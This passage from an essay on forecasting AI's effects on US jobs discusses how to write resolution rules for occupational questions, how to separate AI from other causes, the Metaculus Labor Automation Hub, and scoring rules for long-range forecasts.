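or about 8,100 jobs. Subtracting that and rounding gives a threshold of 316,000. If the true number didn't change at all, there would be only about a 2 percent chance that the estimate fell below the threshold. A true fall of 2.5 percent would have an even chance of showing up, and a true fall of 5 percent would show up about 98 percent of the time.

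The same calculation gives thresholds for the other two occupations, assuming that their errors are larger because they employ fewer people:

| Occupation | SOC code | Jobs, May 2025 | Margin of error on a change | Threshold for May 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims adjusters | 13-1031 | 324,230 | 2.5% | 316,000 |
| Cost estimators | 13-1051 | 224,220 | 2.9% | 217,800 |
| Compensation and benefits specialists | 13-1141 | 112,380 | 4.0% | 107,800 |

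The question also needs a second source. BLS's *Claims Adjusters, Appraisers, Examiners, and Investigators*, a page of its career guide, gives 376,100 jobs for the same code in 2025. That figure comes from the BLS employment projections, which start from OEWS, add the self-employed and draw on other records. Because the figure is 16 percent higher than the OEWS count, it needs its own threshold. Reducing the figure in the same proportion gives a threshold of 366,600.

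The full text could read:

> Will the US have fewer than 316,000 employed claims adjusters in May 2029, according to the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS)? The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) estimated 324,230 jobs in May 2025 for "Claims Adjusters, Examiners, and Investigators", code 13-1031 in the 2018 Standard Occupational Classification. This question resolves Yes if the national estimate for May 2029, which excludes the self-employed, is below 316,000, and No otherwise. The first figure that BLS publishes counts, including any correction within 30 days. If BLS splits the occupation, the question uses the sum of the parts. If BLS merges it with others, the question uses the merged estimate multiplied by the share of those jobs that code 13-1031 held in May 2025, which is 96.6 percent for the broad group 13-1030. If the share is below 90 percent, or if BLS says that a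 change in definition or coverage affects the estimate, a panel of three labor economists, named with two substitutes before the question opens, will decide by majority within 60 days which published figures best match the 2018 definition, and will publish its reasons. If the panel finds no suitable figures, the question is annulled. If BLS has not published a usable OEWS estimate by December 31, 2030, the question uses the 2029 figure for the same occupation in the BLS employment projections, with a threshold of 366,600. If that is also missing on December 31, 2031, the question is annulled.

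BLS projects that the occupation will lose 5 percent of its jobs between 2025 and 2035, partly because software can estimate damage from photographs. A steady decline at that pace would bring the OEWS count to about 317,000 in May 2029, and the question would have roughly a 40 percent chance of resolving Yes. Levanon presumably expects a faster fall. However, the count rose by 10 percent between May 2023 and May 2025, which favors No.

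Levanon could fairly object that if the number of adjusters rose to 345,000 by 2027 and then fell to 330,000 by 2029, the question would resolve No even though the occupation had gone from growing to shrinking, as he predicted. Comparing the 2029 estimate with the highest earlier one would fix this, but the highest of several imprecise estimates is probably too high, so a fall from it would often be due to chance. The best remedy is to ask Levanon which comparison he meant before anyone knows the outcome.

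### Trying to break the question

The first test is a merger, which could well happen. In each of the last two SOC revisions, the OEWS estimates mixed old and new codes for two years, starting in the year of the revision or the year after. If the next revision comes in 2028, either pattern would mean that the May 2029 estimates mix old and new codes.

If BLS publishes only the broad group 13-1030, which adds auto damage appraisers to claims adjusters, the rule still works well. The appraisers are so few that even a 10-point gap in growth would shift the result by only a third of a point. The bigger danger is that someone confuses 13-1030 with 13-1031, the code for claims adjusters alone. The appendix to *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap* describes the same job title appearing under 13-1031 in one government list and under 13-1030 in another. The broad group had 335,790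 jobs in May 2025, 3.6 percent more than the detailed occupation. Anyone who compared the broad group's 2029 figure directly with 316,000 could miss a real fall of 5 percent.

If the statistics merged adjusters with underwriters, the question would go to the panel, because adjusters would hold only 75 percent of the combined jobs. The panel might find separate figures in the employment projections or conclude that no published number fits. The rule would still make the next step clear, but it might not produce an answer.

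Self-employed contractors cause more trouble because OEWS doesn't count them. If insurers move 10,000 adjusters off the payroll and hire them back as contractors, the OEWS count falls to about 314,000 and the question resolves Yes, although just as many people settle claims as before. Outsourcing to a separate claims firm wouldn't have this effect, because OEWS counts that firm's employees too.

The text correctly answers the question in its title, which specifies employed adjusters, but a reader could easily mistake the answer for evidence that AI had replaced people. A second question based on the employment projections, which include the self-employed, would help. If OEWS fell below its threshold and the projections didn't, a shift to contract work would be a likely reason. It wouldn't be certain, because the projections take their self-employment figures from the CPS, which surveys very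 few adjusters.

In the third case, insurers keep the job title, but software values the claims and adjusters only pass on the result. The count stays at 324,000 and the question resolves No. Levanon would have been right that software could take over the procedures but wrong that the jobs would disappear.

The survey form makes this outcome more likely. According to the same appendix, BLS sends large employers a list of 50 to 225 occupations, depending on the industry, and asks how many people work in each. A personnel department that has always entered its claims staff as adjusters has little reason to reconsider when their duties change. Conversely, if an insurer renamed its adjusters "claims automation specialists" and entered them under another occupation, the count would fall even though the same people were doing the same work.

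The separate survey question about the hours adjusters spend negotiating settlements solves this problem. Rewriting the resolution rules wouldn't solve it, and the panel couldn't help because its job is to match published figures to a definition.

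## Separating the effect of AI from other causes

Even if the question "Will nurses' jobs grow by 2035?" resolves cleanly, we learn little about AI from the answer, because many other things affect the number of nurses. An aging population needs more care. Immigration brings in both patients and nurses. High interest rates make new hospital wards expensive to build, tariffs raise the price of equipment, and Congress decides how much Medicare and Medicaid pay hospitals.

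Suppose 3.4 million nurses have jobs today and an aging population alone would raise the number to 3.9 million by 2035. If hospitals use AI for records and monitoring and need 300,000 fewer nurses as a result, there will be 3.6 million, and the question resolves "yes". If Congress also cuts Medicaid and hospitals lay off another 300,000, there will be 3.3 million, and the question resolves "no", even though AI has had the same effect in both cases.

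Slower growth in total employment could also be mistaken for an effect of AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) puts US employment at 176.2 million in 2035, up 3.5 percent from 170.3 million in 2025, after growth of 10.9 percent in the previous decade. Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* attributes part of the slowdown to the aging population and mentions the recent drop in immigration as another likely cause.

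Forecasters can try to isolate the effect of AI by using a baseline, forecasting under different AI scenarios, or comparing similar occupations or firms that use AI to different degrees, but each method is incomplete.

### A baseline without AI

Ideally, forecasters would predict the difference between the actual number of jobs and the number there would have been without AI. Nobody can observe the second number, so they need to use a projection instead. Metaculus' Labor Automation Forecasting Hub uses the BLS projections as a baseline with limited AI. The Hub's median forecast, a fall of 4 percent by 2035, is nearly 13 million jobs below that baseline, but the gap may not be the forecasters' estimate of AI's effect on jobs.

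But the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projections already include some effects of AI. According to the agency's fact sheet *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, BLS studies how AI could affect particular occupations and adjusts its projections where it finds convincing evidence of a change. Most of the adjustments are in computing, the arts and media, legal services, and business, sales and office work. BLS expects office and administrative employment to fall by 4 percent, or 752,100 jobs, partly because of AI tools. It also expects AI to create jobs, and projects 25 percent growth at companies that provide computing infrastructure and process data.

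In its article on the previous round of projections, for 2024–34, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected AI to reduce demand for interpreters, graphic designers and paralegals, and to contribute to a 5.1 percent fall in the number of claims adjusters. *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (Machovec, Rieley and Rolen, 2025) explains the agency's approach with case studies.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projections already include some expected effects of AI, so they are a poor baseline for the occupations where AI matters most. If claims adjusters lose exactly the projected 5.1 percent of their jobs by 2034, all because of AI, a comparison with the baseline would wrongly suggest that AI had no effect. Checking whether exposed occupations fell further below their projections will probably also underestimate the effect of AI, because BLS used published AI exposure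 scores to choose which occupations to examine. The projection for nurses is a better baseline because BLS made most of its adjustments outside healthcare.

The adjustments hardly affect the projected total of 176.2 million jobs, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) assumes full employment. According to the technical note to its *Employment Projections*, the number of jobs follows from the number of people available to work. If AI raised productivity growth equally in every industry, projected output would rise and projected employment would stay the same. The AI adjustments can move jobs between occupations but can't produce a net loss, so the total is a better baseline than the figures for single occupations. Even so, the gap of 13 million jobs reflects more than AI, because Metaculus forecasters have to allow for a possible recession in 2035 and may expect less immigration than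 BLS does.

The baseline also changes from year to year. Projected growth for computer and mathematical occupations fell from 10.1 percent in the 2024–34 round to 7.3 percent in the 2025–35 round. If AI spreads, later rounds will probably include more of its effects and so be closer to the actual outcome. A question should therefore name one release, such as the one published on August 27, 2026.

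A baseline that excludes AI would still be imprecise for a single occupation. BLS's projections for Handel's 27 occupations missed by about 15 points on average, and an error that large could easily hide a 5-point drop in employment caused by AI in one of them. Averaging over many occupations reduces this imprecision.

### Forecasts for different AI scenarios

Forecasters can say what they expect if AI progresses slowly and if it progresses fast, instead of guessing what would have happened without AI. These are conditional forecasts, which predict an outcome given that some other event happens. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collected them between October 2025 and February 2026 from 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in companies or policy organizations, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 401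 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours on average, and only about 3 percent of the invited experts completed it.

The three scenarios describe what AI can do at the end of 2030, whether or not anyone uses it. A capability counts only if AI can do the task as reliably as a professional, at no greater cost. The economists gave each scenario a probability and forecast the labor force participation rate, the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one. The rate was 62.6 percent at the start of 2025.

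| Scenario | Examples of what AI can do by the end of 2030 | Average probability | Participation in 2030 | Participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of freelance programming jobs that take a person a day; most customer complaints | 38.6% | 61.5% | 59.2% |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance programming jobs of up to five days; nearly all customer service | 47.4% | 60.7% | 57.0% |
| Rapid | Better than any freelance programmer, paralegal or bookkeeper; runs companies as well as highly competent executives | 14.0% | 59.3% | 55.0% |
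| Overall forecast | | | 61.0% | 58.3% |

Participation falls even in the slow scenario, largely because the population is aging. Aging should affect all three scenarios about equally, so the 4.2-point difference between the slow and rapid scenarios in 2050 is a better estimate of AI's effect than the fall from today's level is.

The figures depend on who answered. Karger and colleagues gave extra weight to experienced and North American economists because too few of them took part. Without the weights, the 2050 forecast under the rapid scenario would be 58 percent instead of 55. The probabilities may also be out of date. In a separate panel that answered in February and March 2026, the median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20 percent probability, compared with 10 percent in the main survey. The two groups of economists also differed, so the later date may not fully explain the increase.

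### Checking that the forecasts fit together

If the forecasts are consistent, the overall forecast should be close to the average of the three conditional ones, weighted by their probabilities. For 2030, that average is

$$0.386\times61.5+0.474\times60.7+0.140\times59.3\approx60.8,$$

and the economists' overall forecast was 61.0. For 2050 the same calculation gives 57.6, against an overall forecast of 58.3. The difference of 0.7 points is equivalent to about 2 million adults.

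The economists didn't necessarily make a mistake, because the rule holds exactly for the means of one forecaster, and these figures are medians of a group. Suppose a forecaster sees an 80 percent chance that participation will be 62 percent and a 20 percent chance that it will be 50 percent. Their median is 62 percent, because more than half of the probability lies there, while their mean is 59.6 percent, and both numbers correctly describe their beliefs.

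Combining different people's forecasts adds another complication, because those who think rapid progress is likely may also expect it to do less damage. Economists who gave the rapid scenario an above-median probability expected participation of 56.0 percent in 2050 if it happened, and the others expected 54.3 percent. The difference is small and could be due to chance, but multiplying the group's average probability by its typical forecast leaves out any such link.

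Yes-or-no questions avoid the difficulty with medians. If a forecaster gives the probability that participation will be below 58 percent in each of the three scenarios, the average of those answers, weighted by how likely they think each scenario is, must equal their overall probability. Such questions are therefore better for catching inconsistent forecasts.

### What economists expect for different kinds of work

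Each participant also ranked ten occupational groups, drawn from the 43 in an international classification, by expected job growth between 2025 and 2030, and marked where growth gave way to decline. Most economists expected growth in groups including personal care workers, personal service workers and health professionals, and decline among clerks, machine operators and assemblers. Asking them to assume rapid AI progress hardly changed the ranking, which showed no relationship with AI exposure scores.

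If economists rank health professionals highly whether AI progresses fast or slowly, their reason may well be that the population is aging, so the top of the list is weaker evidence than it looks that relationships will stay valuable. The survey could also have missed a real difference between the scenarios, because only about 16 economists ranked each group, which gives the share who expected growth a margin of error of up to 25 percentage points.

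Forecasts of employment shares moved more. Economists expected care and service jobs to make up 52.5 percent of the labor force in 2050 overall, and 57.1 percent after rapid progress. This category also covers shops, transport and utilities, so it is much broader than relational work. Economists also expected a smaller share of adults to be in the labor force after rapid progress. Multiplying the job shares by the participation forecasts implies that about 30.6 percent of adults would have care and service jobs overall, and 31.4 percent after rapid progress. These figures are rough because they are products of medians, but they suggest that most of the increase in the share comes from the loss of other jobs.

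### Where economists disagree

People who argue about AI and jobs may disagree about how good AI will get or about what a given level of AI would do to the economy. The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that the disagreement is mainly about AI. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variance of the forecasts, a measure of how widely they spread. If $Y$ is the outcome and $S$ the scenario,

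$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=E[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid S)]+\operatorname{Var}(E[Y\mid S]).$$

The first term is the spread of outcomes within a scenario, and the second is the spread between scenarios. Each term then splits into individual forecasters' uncertainty and disagreement between forecasters.

Economists' disagreement about what would happen within a scenario accounted for 39.7 percent of the variance in their forecasts of participation in 2050. Disagreement about which scenario was likely accounted for 0.2 percent, and nearly all the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty. As an example of disagreement within a scenario, 15 economists thought the economy would grow by at least 5 percent a year up to 2030 if AI progressed rapidly. Their median forecast for participation in 2050 in that scenario was 46.6 percent, and the other 44 economists' median was 58.0 percent. The difference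 is equivalent to about 30 million people.

Some of the disagreement attributed to economics may actually be about AI. One economist may picture AI that only just meets the description of rapid progress while another pictures AI far beyond it, and the method counts any resulting difference in their forecasts as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think this matters little because the participants' written explanations suggested that they understood the scenarios similarly. The figure for disagreement about AI is also small partly because the typical economist expects the pace of AI progress to matter little. The slow and rapid forecasts differ by only 4.2 points, so moving 40 percent of the probability from slow to rapid would change the overall forecast by less than 2 points.

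### Who decides which scenario happened

The survey asked participants to imagine a panel of AI experts, economists and policy specialists at the end of 2030, and to forecast which scenario its members would choose most often. Someone would have to assemble that panel before the conditional forecasts could be scored. Participants also had to predict the panel's judgments as well as the progress of AI, and its members might well disagree if AI had become excellent at programming while household robots still struggled to wash dishes.

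Another problem is that the first participation forecast is for the beginning of 2030, but the panel would judge AI as it stood at the end of that year. If AI first met the rapid description in October 2030, the rapid forecast would count even though AI was not yet that capable when the government measured participation.

A question writer can avoid both problems by choosing a condition that a published figure will settle before the outcome is known. Metaculus also runs conditional questions, and one could ask about nurses' jobs in 2035 if a named survey finds that at least 40 percent of US workers use AI daily in 2030. This condition measures AI use instead of capability, and use is closer to what would change hospital staffing.

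Only one scenario can happen, so most conditional forecasts go untested even when the condition is well chosen. If the economists are right that rapid progress has a 14 percent chance of happening, there is an 86 percent chance that nobody will score their forecasts for it.

### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal estimate

Karger and colleagues use the difference between the slow and rapid scenarios to estimate how many jobs would be lost to AI. A 4.2-point gap in participation among 270 million adults is about 11 million people, which they round to 10 million. This estimate treats the slow scenario as a world without AI. The Congressional Budget Office projects a participation rate of 62.2 percent in 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study. Measured against that projection, rapid progress would lower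 participation by 7.2 points, or about 19 million people.

Karger and colleagues also caution that the gap is not a clean causal effect, because a world with rapid AI progress would probably differ from one with slow progress in other ways. A conditional forecast describes what we should expect if we learn that AI has progressed rapidly, while a causal estimate describes what would change if AI progressed rapidly and everything that doesn't depend on AI stayed the same. The two differ when something else affects both AI and jobs.

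Cheap credit could contribute to both rapid AI progress and growth in the number of nurses, because AI companies borrow to build data centers and hospitals borrow to build wards. In an invented example, cheap and expensive credit are equally likely. Rapid AI progress has a 40 percent chance if credit is cheap and a 10 percent chance if it is expensive. Without rapid AI progress, the number of nurses grows by 12 percent if credit is cheap and by 2 percent if it is expensive. Rapid AI progress lowers that growth by 3 percentage points in either case.

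If we learn that AI has progressed rapidly, the chance that credit was cheap is 80 percent. If it has not, the chance is 40 percent. The difference between the two conditional forecasts is therefore

$$-3+(0.8-0.4)\times10=+1\text{ percentage point}.$$

In the example, AI destroys nursing jobs, yet a forecaster who got every probability right would expect nursing to grow by 7 percent with rapid AI progress and 6 percent without it. A reader could wrongly conclude that AI creates nursing jobs.

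The forecaster can remove the distortion by also conditioning on credit. When credit is cheap, growth is 9 percent with rapid progress and 12 percent without it, which gives the correct effect of −3 percentage points. But this works only for common causes the forecaster has thought of, and each one at least doubles the number of conditional questions, though still only one will resolve.

### Comparing similar occupations or firms

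A comparison of outcomes doesn't require anyone to forecast a world without AI. The researcher finds two groups that other causes should affect in the same way, only one of which uses AI much, and compares the changes in their employment:

$$\text{estimated effect}=\Delta\text{jobs}_{\text{more AI}}-\Delta\text{jobs}_{\text{less AI}}.$$

If insurers that use AI cut their claims adjusters by 8 percent and similar insurers without it cut theirs by 3 percent, AI probably accounts for about 5 of the 8 percentage points, because interest rates and new regulations should have affected both groups.

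Researchers can do the same with occupations. Dominski and Lee (2025), for example, related changes in employment and working hours across occupations to advances in what AI can do. According to TechInformed, the highest of BLS's AI exposure categories contains 206 occupations. A forecaster could fix that list now and ask whether employment in those occupations will grow by a smaller percentage than employment in all others between May 2025 and May 2035.

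Health care can easily distort such a comparison. The Daily Herald reported on 18 occupations exposed to AI, including medical secretaries, whose numbers are rising as health care grows. Without them, employment in the group fell by 1.6 percent in the year to May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8 percent. In its 2024–34 projections, BLS expected AI to make all secretaries more productive, but it projected 4.2 percent growth for medical secretaries and a 5.8 percent decline for legal secretaries. Demand for care explains much of that difference. Comparing occupations within one industry, as Levanon does, reduces this problem. Question writers should also state in advance which occupations they exclude.

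Firms that adopt AI also differ in other ways from firms that don't. A fast-growing insurer may buy AI tools and hire adjusters at the same time, which would make AI appear to increase employment. Karger and colleagues cite a study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who found declines in early-career employment in Denmark like those in US payroll data. The declines were not strongly linked to whether a firm had adopted generative AI, so something else may have caused them. Public statistics such as OEWS don't report employment by firms' use of AI, so a question that compares firms by AI use would have to rely on a special survey or a research paper.

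Even a fair comparison measures only the difference between groups. If insurers with AI take customers from insurers without it, and both groups start with the same number of staff, the first might grow by 4 percent while the second shrinks by 4 percent. The estimated effect would be 8 percentage points, although the total number of jobs hadn't changed. If AI lowered many people's incomes and they bought less insurance, both groups would shrink, and the comparison wouldn't show that loss. By 2035 there may be hardly any insurers without AI left to use for comparison.

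### When to ask only what happens

Whether the cause matters depends on who will use the forecast. A student considering a nursing degree needs to know whether nurses will have jobs at decent pay in 2035. The answer is equally useful whether AI, aging or Congress is responsible, so a question about the outcome is enough. A legislature considering a tax on AI needs a causal estimate of AI's effect on jobs.

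Forecasters should leave out the cause of a change when nobody could establish it afterwards. To resolve the question "Will AI cause the number of nurses to fall by 2035?", judges would have to decide what would have happened without AI. Economists' forecasts differ widely even when they all assume the same AI scenario, so a panel of economists would probably disagree about the past as well. Forecasting only the number of nurses avoids that disagreement.

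A question about outcomes can still account for some causes other than AI. One option is to forecast the number of nurses per thousand people aged 65 and over. If the number of nurses grows by 10 percent while the older population grows by 20 percent, the ratio falls by about 8 percent, which would not show up in a forecast of the number alone. The forecaster can also add separate questions about immigration, the unemployment rate and Medicare spending. If the ratio falls by 2035 and those three turn out as expected, AI becomes a more likely explanation, though hospitals might also have found other ways to manage with fewer nurses.

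## Building a set of questions and scoring it over a decade

A question about nurses would settle little of the claim about judgment and relationships, even if it allowed for the aging population. Suppose someone thinks the claim is as likely to be true as false. They expect nursing jobs to grow by 2035 with a probability of 80 percent if it is true and 60 percent if it is false, because older patients will need care either way. If the jobs do grow, their probability that the claim is true should rise only to

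$$\frac{0.5\times0.8}{0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.6}\approx57\text{ percent}.$$

The question would also cover only one occupation and one meaning of "stay valuable". A set of questions can cover several of each, and the pattern of answers can rule out explanations that would fit any single answer.

### A set of 24 questions

A compact set has four measures for three groups of occupations at two dates, 2030 and 2035.

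| Measure | What to forecast for each group | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Change in the number of jobs since 2025 | OEWS |
| Pay | Change in average hourly pay since 2025, after inflation and with the mix of workers held fixed | CPS |
| Wage bill | Change in the group's share of all wages since 2025 | OEWS |
| Task share | Percentage of a fixed list of tasks that people still do, weighted by the hours the tasks took in 2027 | A new survey of workers |

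Spending is missing because the official categories don't record whether a person or a machine provided the service.

A single O*NET release can define the groups. Relational roles have high scores for contact and care, judgment roles have high scores for consequential decisions, and the comparison group has low scores for both. Nurses score high on both sets of measures, so the forecaster has to assign them to a group beforehand. The groups should also have a similar spread of AI exposure. If the comparison group were mostly data-entry clerks, almost any other work would look resilient. Pooling occupations also provides enough CPS respondents to estimate pay.

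The task survey is the expensive part. At about $10,000 per occupation per round, surveying three occupations from each group in 2027, 2030 and 2035 would cost about $270,000 before fees and staff. Without it, only the 18 questions about jobs, pay and the wage bill remain.

Forecasters on both sides should agree in advance what each pattern would mean. In the table below, a measure "holds up" if it is at least as high as at the start.

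| Jobs | Pay | Wage bill | Task share | Comparison group's jobs and pay | Meaning for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold up | Holds up | Holds up | Holds up | Fall | The claim was right, including for people who need a job |
| Hold up | Holds up | Holds up | Holds up | Hold up | AI has not yet put the claim to the test |
| Fall | Rises | Holds up | Holds up | Either | The work stayed valuable but supports fewer people |
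| Fall | Holds up | Falls | Holds up | Either | People still do the work, but employers need less of their time |
| Hold up | Falls | Falls | Holds up | Either | People kept the work and lost the pay |
| Hold up | Holds up | Holds up | Falls | Either | The job survived, but software does what made it judgment or relational work |
| Fall | Falls | Falls | Falls | Hold up | The claim was wrong |
| Fall | Falls | Falls | Falls | Fall | Most work lost value, through AI or a depression |

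Relational and judgment roles may end up in different rows, which would show that only half the claim was right. The row may also change between 2030 and 2035. For example, if nursing held up until robots could lift patients, the 2030 answers would appear to support the claim but the 2035 answers would not.

Separate answers to the 24 questions don't determine how likely each row is. If a forecaster gives a 70 percent chance that relational jobs hold up and a 70 percent chance that relational pay does, the chance that both do could be anywhere from 40 to 70 percent. Forecasters should also give a probability to each row, including an extra row for any other pattern.

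### The Labor Automation Forecasting Hub

Metaculus launched its Labor Automation Forecasting Hub in April 2026 with 93 questions about jobs, pay, hours, new graduates and the wider economy. It is the largest live set of forecasts on the subject. Metaculus picked occupations from OEWS that researchers rate as having high or low vulnerability to AI, that employ many people, or that the media often discuss. It also wanted enough variety for most visitors to find an occupation close to their own.

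Anyone can take part, and the published forecast is a median that gives recent answers more weight. Metaculus employs five Pro Forecasters for the project, who have top scores on at least 75 resolved questions and must explain their reasoning. The prizes total $35,000, with $20,000 for long-term accuracy, $10,000 for accuracy on questions that close by the end of 2030, and $5,000 for good comments.

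Metaculus (2026) publishes the full distributions in a separate table. On December 5, 2026, the forecasts for 2035 compared with 2025 included these, in percent:

| Occupation | Jobs, median | Jobs, middle half of the distribution | Hourly pay, median | Implied total pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All employees | −2.2 | −11.3 to +4.5 | +3.0 | +1 |
| Registered nurses | +11.8 | +1.4 to +28.7 | +10.8 | +24 |
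| Restaurant servers | −1.8 | −14.4 to +11.6 | not asked | |
| K-12 teachers | −3.3 | −13.1 to +4.3 | not asked | |
| General managers | −4.6 | −18.0 to +8.0 | not asked | |
| Lawyers and law clerks | −5.2 | −19.0 to +7.8 | not asked | |
| Financial specialists | −9.7 | −26.8 to +3.6 | +10.0 | −1 |
| Software developers | −10.4 | −31.8 to +4.9 | +9.7 | −2 |

The last column is the product of the two medians, so it is only a rough guide. It suggests that forecasters expect employers to spend about as much on developers in 2035 as in 2025, but to employ a tenth fewer of them.

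The forecasts have become less negative since the launch. The three occupations with the worst outlook in April (developers, financial specialists and sales representatives for services) had an average forecast of −17.2 percent then and −9.6 percent in December. The Hub's front page still gave −4 percent for all employment when the table gave −2.2 percent. The newer figure narrows the gap between Metaculus forecasters and the BLS projection for 2035 from nearly 13 million jobs to nearly 10 million. Some forecasters may have changed their minds, and new ones may have joined. Anyone who wants to judge these forecasts in 2036 will need dated copies of them.

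### Are the pay forecasts adjusted for inflation?

The Metaculus questions about wages in single occupations are almost certainly about real wages, meaning wages adjusted for inflation. Their titles leave out the word "real", which appears in the title of the question about all employees, *What will the percent change of the real hourly median wage*, but the table's label for that question leaves it out too. Forecasters who answered *What will the percent change of the hourly median wage* for software developers also gave lower inflation as a reason to expect "real wage growth".

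The size of the forecasts supports this reading. At 2.5 percent inflation, prices would rise 28 percent in ten years, so a developer whose pay rose 9.7 percent in dollars would be about 14 percent worse off. That is hard to reconcile with the forecasters' argument that AI will make developers more productive and raise their pay.

Frazier and Turan (2026), the latter the chief executive of Metaculus, discuss the combination of fewer jobs and higher wages as a "wage paradox" in a podcast about the Hub. Part of the paradox could be a composition effect. If the worst-paid 10.4 percent of developers left and nobody else got a raise, the new median would be the old 55th percentile. If a developer at the 75th percentile earns 30 percent more than the median, this alone would raise the median by about 5 percent, or half of the forecast increase.

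### The forecast if AI stagnates

Metaculus also asks how employment will change if AI stays at roughly its 2026 level. The median for 2035 is +0.7 percent, 2.9 points above the main forecast, a difference of about 5 million jobs.

But different groups of people answered the two questions. The main question had 61 forecasters and the stagnation question had 48, so at least 13 people skipped the second. If they were unusually pessimistic, the forecasts would show a gap even if every forecaster thought that further progress made no difference. Metaculus plans to compare answers from the same Pro Forecasters, which would remove this problem.

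The stagnation forecast is also 2.8 points below BLS's projection of 3.5 percent growth. Taken at face value, this means only about half of the disagreement between Metaculus forecasters and BLS concerns further progress in AI. The rest could come from the spread of existing AI, lower immigration or the chance of a recession in 2035. A recession doesn't explain much of the expected fall, because the median is still −1.2 percent among the 41 people who forecast employment on the condition that GDP grows.

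### What the Hub tests

The Hub's forecasts partly test the claim about judgment and relationships. The median forecasts for 2035 average +2.3 percent for nurses, teachers and servers, who do relational work, and −6.5 percent for managers, lawyers and financial specialists, who work mostly with judgment. Forecasters therefore seem to expect relational work to hold up better than judgment as a source of jobs. However, this grouping was made after the forecasts, a mistake that a fixed list of roles prevents. The middle halves of the distributions also overlap a great deal.

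Even the nurse forecast gives little evidence of why patients might want a human. Forecasters who answered Metaculus' *What will the percent change in people employed as registered nurses* cite the aging population, legal staffing requirements, the physical nature of the work and the slow approval of new technology. When forecasting pay, they also cite the limited number of places at nursing schools. Teacher numbers, by contrast, are expected to fall, largely because there will be fewer children. In Metaculus' *K-12 Teachers*, the Pro Forecaster Nathan Metzger argues that good teachers relate to students "through their shared humanity", which an AI can't match. That is close to the claim, but a headcount that falls with the birth rate can't test it. The number of teachers per thousand pupils would be a better measure.

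The Hub covers labor's share of national income but not each occupation's wage bill. Its pay questions cover only five occupations, and nursing is the only relational one. It has no questions about which tasks people still do or whether a role will keep both its jobs and its pay. The count of developers can also mislead because OEWS leaves out the self-employed. Forecasters who answered Metaculus' *What will the percent change in people employed as software developers* list a move into self-employment as a reason the count could fall.

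Someone could build most of the 24-question set by adding pay and wage-bill questions for the Hub's existing occupations and grouping them by a published rule. The task survey would still need its own funding.

### Scoring a distribution

In 2036, Metaculus will compare each forecaster's distribution with a single published number. Suppose two forecasters, Ana and Ben, divide the possible changes in developers' jobs into four ranges:

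| | Fall of more than 30% | Fall of 10 to 30% | Change of less than 10% | Growth of more than 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 30% | 50% | 10% |
| Ben | 10% | 30% | 10% | 50% |

The number of jobs then falls by 20 percent. Ana and Ben both gave the range containing that result a probability of 30 percent, so they get the same logarithmic score, $\ln 0.3=-1.20$. But Ben put half of his probability on growth, which was much further from the truth than the range Ana thought most likely.

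The continuous ranked probability score captures the difference. Simplified to the three thresholds between the ranges, it adds up

$$\sum_k (F_k-o_k)^2,$$

where $F_k$ is the forecaster's probability that the change would be below threshold $k$, and $o_k$ is 1 if it was and 0 if it wasn't. A low total is good.

- Below −30 percent: both said 10 percent and it didn't happen, so each gets $0.1^2=0.01$.
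- Below −10 percent: both said 40 percent and it happened, so each gets $0.6^2=0.36$.
- Below +10 percent: it happened. Ana said 90 percent and gets 0.01, while Ben said 50 percent and gets 0.25.

Ana's total is 0.38 and Ben's is 0.62. *Scoring Rules* describes this as the difference between local rules, which depend only on the probability given to the actual outcome, and global rules, which depend on the whole distribution.

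The logarithmic score better rewards forecasters who foresaw an extreme outcome. Suppose the jobs fall by 60 percent, and a third forecaster, Carla, made the same forecast as Ana but moved 9 of the 10 percentage points in the lowest range to the third range. Carla's logarithmic score is −4.61 and Ana's is −2.30, so Carla's penalty is twice as large. On the ranked score, Carla's total is 1.47 and Ana's is 1.18, so Carla's is only about 24 percent higher. Much of the dispute about advanced AI concerns extreme outcomes, so a ten-year set should report both scores.

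Metaculus uses the logarithmic score. For a numerical question, it applies this score to the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the outcome, and it adds a small constant to every curve so that nobody can score minus infinity. If the outcome lies outside the question's range, it scores the probability the forecaster put beyond that end of the range.

The platform's Baseline score compares a forecast with a flat distribution over the question's range. The nurse question has a range of about 160 percentage points, judging by the widths in the Hub's table, so the flat distribution treats enormous changes as no less likely than small ones. Almost any sensible forecast would beat it. A fairer benchmark is a distribution centered on the BLS projection or on past growth, with a spread based on how far such projections have missed before. The BLS errors for Handel's 27 occupations give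 a first idea of that spread.

### Keeping forecasters honest for ten years

Metaculus will award its $20,000 long-term prize in 2036. At an interest rate of 5 percent, that is worth about $12,000 today. If 60 people shared it equally, each would earn roughly $200 in today's money for ten years of careful updates. Some will lose interest or leave the platform long before 2036.

Metaculus partly counters this by averaging scores over time. A forecast counts for as long as it stands, and a forecaster scores zero for the period before their first one. Someone who answers in 2026 can therefore earn points for nine years that someone who joins in 2035 misses. This rewards starting early, but forecasters still have to wait until 2036 for the reward.

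Near-term questions resolve sooner. The Hub has employment questions for 2027 about nurses, designers, sales representatives, financial specialists and developers. But people who disagree about 2035 may agree about 2027. A forecaster who expects most developer jobs to vanish in the early 2030s and one who expects no change could both predict a 1 percent fall by 2027, and the result wouldn't favor either of them. A near-term question helps only if the two sides answer it differently. One candidate is the share of workers who use AI daily in 2030, for which the middle half of the Hub's distribution runs from 38 to 65 percent.

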